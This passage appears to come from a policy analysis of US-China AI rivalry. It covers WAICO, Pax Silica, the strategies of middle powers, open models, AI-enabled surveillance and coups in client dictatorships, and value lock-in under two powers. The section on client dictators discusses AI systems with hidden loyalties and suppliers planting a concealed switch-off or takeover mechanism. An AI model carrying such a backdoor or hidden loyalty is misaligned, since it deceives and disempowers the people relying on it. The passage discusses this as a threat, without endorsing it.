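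China has also founded an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. WAICO is outside the United Nations system, and its founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to Caixin Global (2026). *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from Tsinghua University's CISS, notes that China offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses around the same time.

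WAICO has done little so far. China became the first country to ratify the agreement creating it only in November, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). By then the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

Each side accuses the other of building a bloc. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the declaration's signatories an "exclusive small circle". But most countries have not yet joined either camp, even if AI has two leading powers. Pax Silica and WAICO together have at most 63 members, so about two-thirds or more of the world's countries belong to neither.

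### How other countries have responded

Winter-Levy and Leicht describe three strategies: joining one side, hedging between the two, and building AI at home. Most governments mix them.

Britain has moved closest to the United States, but in December 2025 the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with it over British food safety standards. An ally that has given up its other options is easier to pressure on matters unrelated to AI.

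The Gulf states have money and cheap energy, which AI companies need. The UAE once bought from both the United States and China, but its leading AI company, G42, removed Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The UAE gave up some freedom of choice in return for better chips. Egypt might have made a similar trade in the 1950s if the United States had agreed to support the Aswan High Dam only if Egypt refused Soviet weapons. The UAE also develops its own open models.

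India joined Pax Silica early in 2026. Some commentators quoted by the Carnegie Endowment saw the group as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. That may be a good reason to join, since members are less likely to be targeted. India also backs a national language model, and American companies have promised to invest billions of dollars there. Its size still helps it bargain, as it did during the Cold War.

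Malaysia has tried to attract data centres from both sides. The November rule makes this harder, since a Malaysian company now needs a licence for advanced chips, while an American company operating in Malaysia usually doesn't. Data centres with large Chinese customers may also need a licence to keep serving them.

The European Union is paying for large computing centres called gigafactories. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in November that it planned seven, costing about €30 billion. France has its own model developer, Mistral. Europe's greatest advantage is the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that every manufacturer of advanced chips needs. But ASML's machines contain American technology, and the Netherlands has restricted sales to China under American pressure, so the Dutch government is less free to use this advantage than it seems.

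Segal notes that middle powers hope to gain an edge in some part of the supply chain and to benefit from using AI even if others invent it. This is more realistic than trying to copy the whole supply chain. A country with excellent robot factories has something to trade for access to models, even without the world's largest data centre.

### Whether most countries will fall behind

Winter-Levy and Leicht argue that countries cannot catch up in AI as they did with earlier technologies. More compute produces better models, which attract more users, whose payments buy more compute. They estimate that the United States and China have 90 percent of the world's computing power and employ 70 percent of its top machine-learning researchers. Other countries would still suffer from AI-assisted crime and lost jobs, but they would have less tax revenue and expertise to deal with them.

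Cheap open models are the best reason to doubt this. If anyone can download a model that is only months behind the best one, countries that have never trained a large model may still get most of the benefits of AI. Kenya, for example, could help nurses or translate school books with a model that is good enough for those tasks but not the world's best, and such a model may well be free.

A delay in getting better models matters more for tasks that involve an opponent or competitor who may already have them. A bank's network is harder to defend if criminals have a better model, and a similar disadvantage applies to weapons and to companies competing for the same customers. Summarising a hospital's records is no harder when another country has a better model. The availability of open models is therefore a good reply to the argument in health care and education, but a poor one in cybersecurity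 and defence.

They also depend on someone continuing to release them. If Chinese companies stopped, then after two years a country that had been eight months behind would be almost three years behind, unless it could improve the models itself. The companies might stop because they wanted to charge for their best work, or because the Chinese government decided the models had become too useful to its enemies.

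Running a model costs money too. Winter-Levy and Leicht accept that smaller models could make access cheaper, but note that each new generation of frontier systems has needed more computing power to run. A poor country might have a free model that can do the work of a thousand engineers, but only enough chips to run ten copies of it.

Their prediction is probably too bleak for AI that improves steadily, since followers can copy much of it cheaply. It is more convincing if AI starts speeding up AI research, because the best systems might then pull far ahead or disappear from the market. Governments would have little time to react, so it makes sense for them to keep some chips, skilled people and a usable open model at home even if foreign services are better.

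### Whether AI would protect client dictators

Dictators usually need thousands of people to watch everyone else. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees in 1989, and even more informers, for a population of some 16 million. A language model could do much of the reading that such surveillance requires. If each of 16 million people wrote or said 2,000 recorded words a day, and a cheap model could process a million tokens (pieces of words) for 10 cents, reading all of it would cost about $1.6 million a year. This rough calculation leaves out the cost of collecting the words and arresting people, but it suggests that a poor dictatorship could afford this kind of surveillance without a patron's money.

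Governments already buy surveillance technology from abroad when they feel threatened. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, 2023) counted 201 Chinese export deals for facial recognition and 128 American ones between 2008 and 2021. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy this technology from China, especially in years of unrest. The paper found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States.

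The buyers' political institutions declined around the time of the purchases, but this does not prove that the cameras caused the decline, because a government that is about to become more repressive has good reason to buy cameras first. The same economists found stronger evidence inside China, where local governments bought more facial recognition after protests and had fewer protests afterwards. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, by Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter, later found that Huawei projects were followed by more digital repression in autocracies but not in democracies. Domestic courts and elections therefore seem to matter as much as the seller. All of this research concerns older technology that could recognise faces but not read a population's messages.

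Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a more serious danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The soldiers and officials a ruler depends on sometimes refuse orders. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler would no longer need their consent. Davidson and his co-authors worry about systems built to obey one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and small groups that have sole access to the most powerful AI.

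They wrote mainly about countries at the forefront of AI, but their argument also applies to client states. In Casey's data, military coups ended many American-backed dictatorships but no Soviet-backed ones. If AI let a ruler do without ambitious officers, American clients might become as durable as Soviet clients were.

A client would still be vulnerable to its foreign supplier, which could build in a hidden way to switch off the system or take it over. The client might never find it. Mobutu stayed in power for years after losing most of his Western aid because he could still bribe and manipulate the people around him. But if a dictator's police force consisted largely of foreign AI, the supplier could take it from him within hours.

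AI could also help insiders remove a ruler. If a few people control the systems that command drones and read private messages, one of them might be able to seize power without winning over any army units. AI therefore seems most likely to protect a dictator from popular uprisings, less likely to protect him from his closest associates, and least likely to protect him from the country that supplies the AI.

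Rivalry between two suppliers would weaken any attempt to use this power for good. If the United States threatened to withdraw AI from an abusive government, that government could turn to China, as clients could turn to the other superpower during the Cold War. The requirements the Department of Commerce named for Qatar cover keeping chips secure and knowing who uses them, but not how the Qatari government may use AI on its own people. CNAS recommends that the United States counter authoritarian digital infrastructure and also avoid needlessly limiting other countries' choices, two goals that are hard to combine when the customer is an authoritarian government.

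### Whether a second power prevents lock-in

If one country gained permanent control of the world with AI, people who hated its rule would have nowhere to go and no outside government to help them. A second power could take in refugees, support dissidents, and show people that another way of running a country works better.

Suppose any power that fixes its political order for good has a 30 percent chance of fixing a terrible one. The table compares one power with two that rule equal numbers of people, if their outcomes are independent. (The numbers are invented.)

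| Outcome | One power | Two powers |
|---|---|---|
| Terrible everywhere | 30% | 9% |
| Terrible in one half of the world | Impossible | 42% |
| Acceptable everywhere | 70% | 49% |
| Average share of people under a terrible order | 30% | 30% |

A second power makes a terrible order everywhere much less likely, but it doesn't by itself reduce the expected share of people living under one. That share falls only if people can leave or the better order influences the worse one. If half the people in a terrible bloc could move to an acceptable one, the expected share would fall to about 20 percent. Rivalry could also make both governments harsher. If it raised each bloc's chance of a terrible order to 40 percent, the expected share would rise to 40 percent without migration, and the chance of a terrible order everywhere would be 16 percent.

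East Germany shows both the value of an alternative and how a government can close it off. Roughly 3 million people, about a sixth of the population, left for the West between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall. East Germans could still watch West German television, and when Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, thousands escaped that way. AI could make a closed border much harder to cross and foreign broadcasts easier to block.

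Two powers might also prefer to leave each other alone. Each could make its own political order permanent, return people who tried to escape, and promise not to support the other's dissidents. Other countries would lose most of their bargaining power, because each country would have only one possible patron. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could preserve a set of values and keep pursuing them for millions of years or more. They thought this would be feasible if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to it. With two AI powers, only two governments would have to agree, which would make this kind of bargain easier to reach, as it would a safety agreement.

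The Cold War superpowers came close to an agreement not to interfere in each other's blocs in Europe, but it ended when Soviet leaders let the revolts of 1989 succeed. If AI replaced the soldiers and police who might refuse to shoot protesters, and kept a leader like Gorbachev from coming to power, change from inside would be much less likely. Pressure from the other bloc might then be the only thing that could end a bad regime, and an agreement not to interfere would remove that pressure.

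But such an agreement would be hard to keep. If one bloc's economy grew 1 percentage point a year faster than the other's, it would double in relative size in about 70 years, and the slower bloc would have reason to fear it long before then. To make the arrangement permanent, the two governments would have to limit their growth and weapons and let each other verify the limits. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to anything so intrusive. Two governments might manage it with AI inspectors they both trusted, so inspection technology that could make AI safer could also help two bad regimes stay in power.
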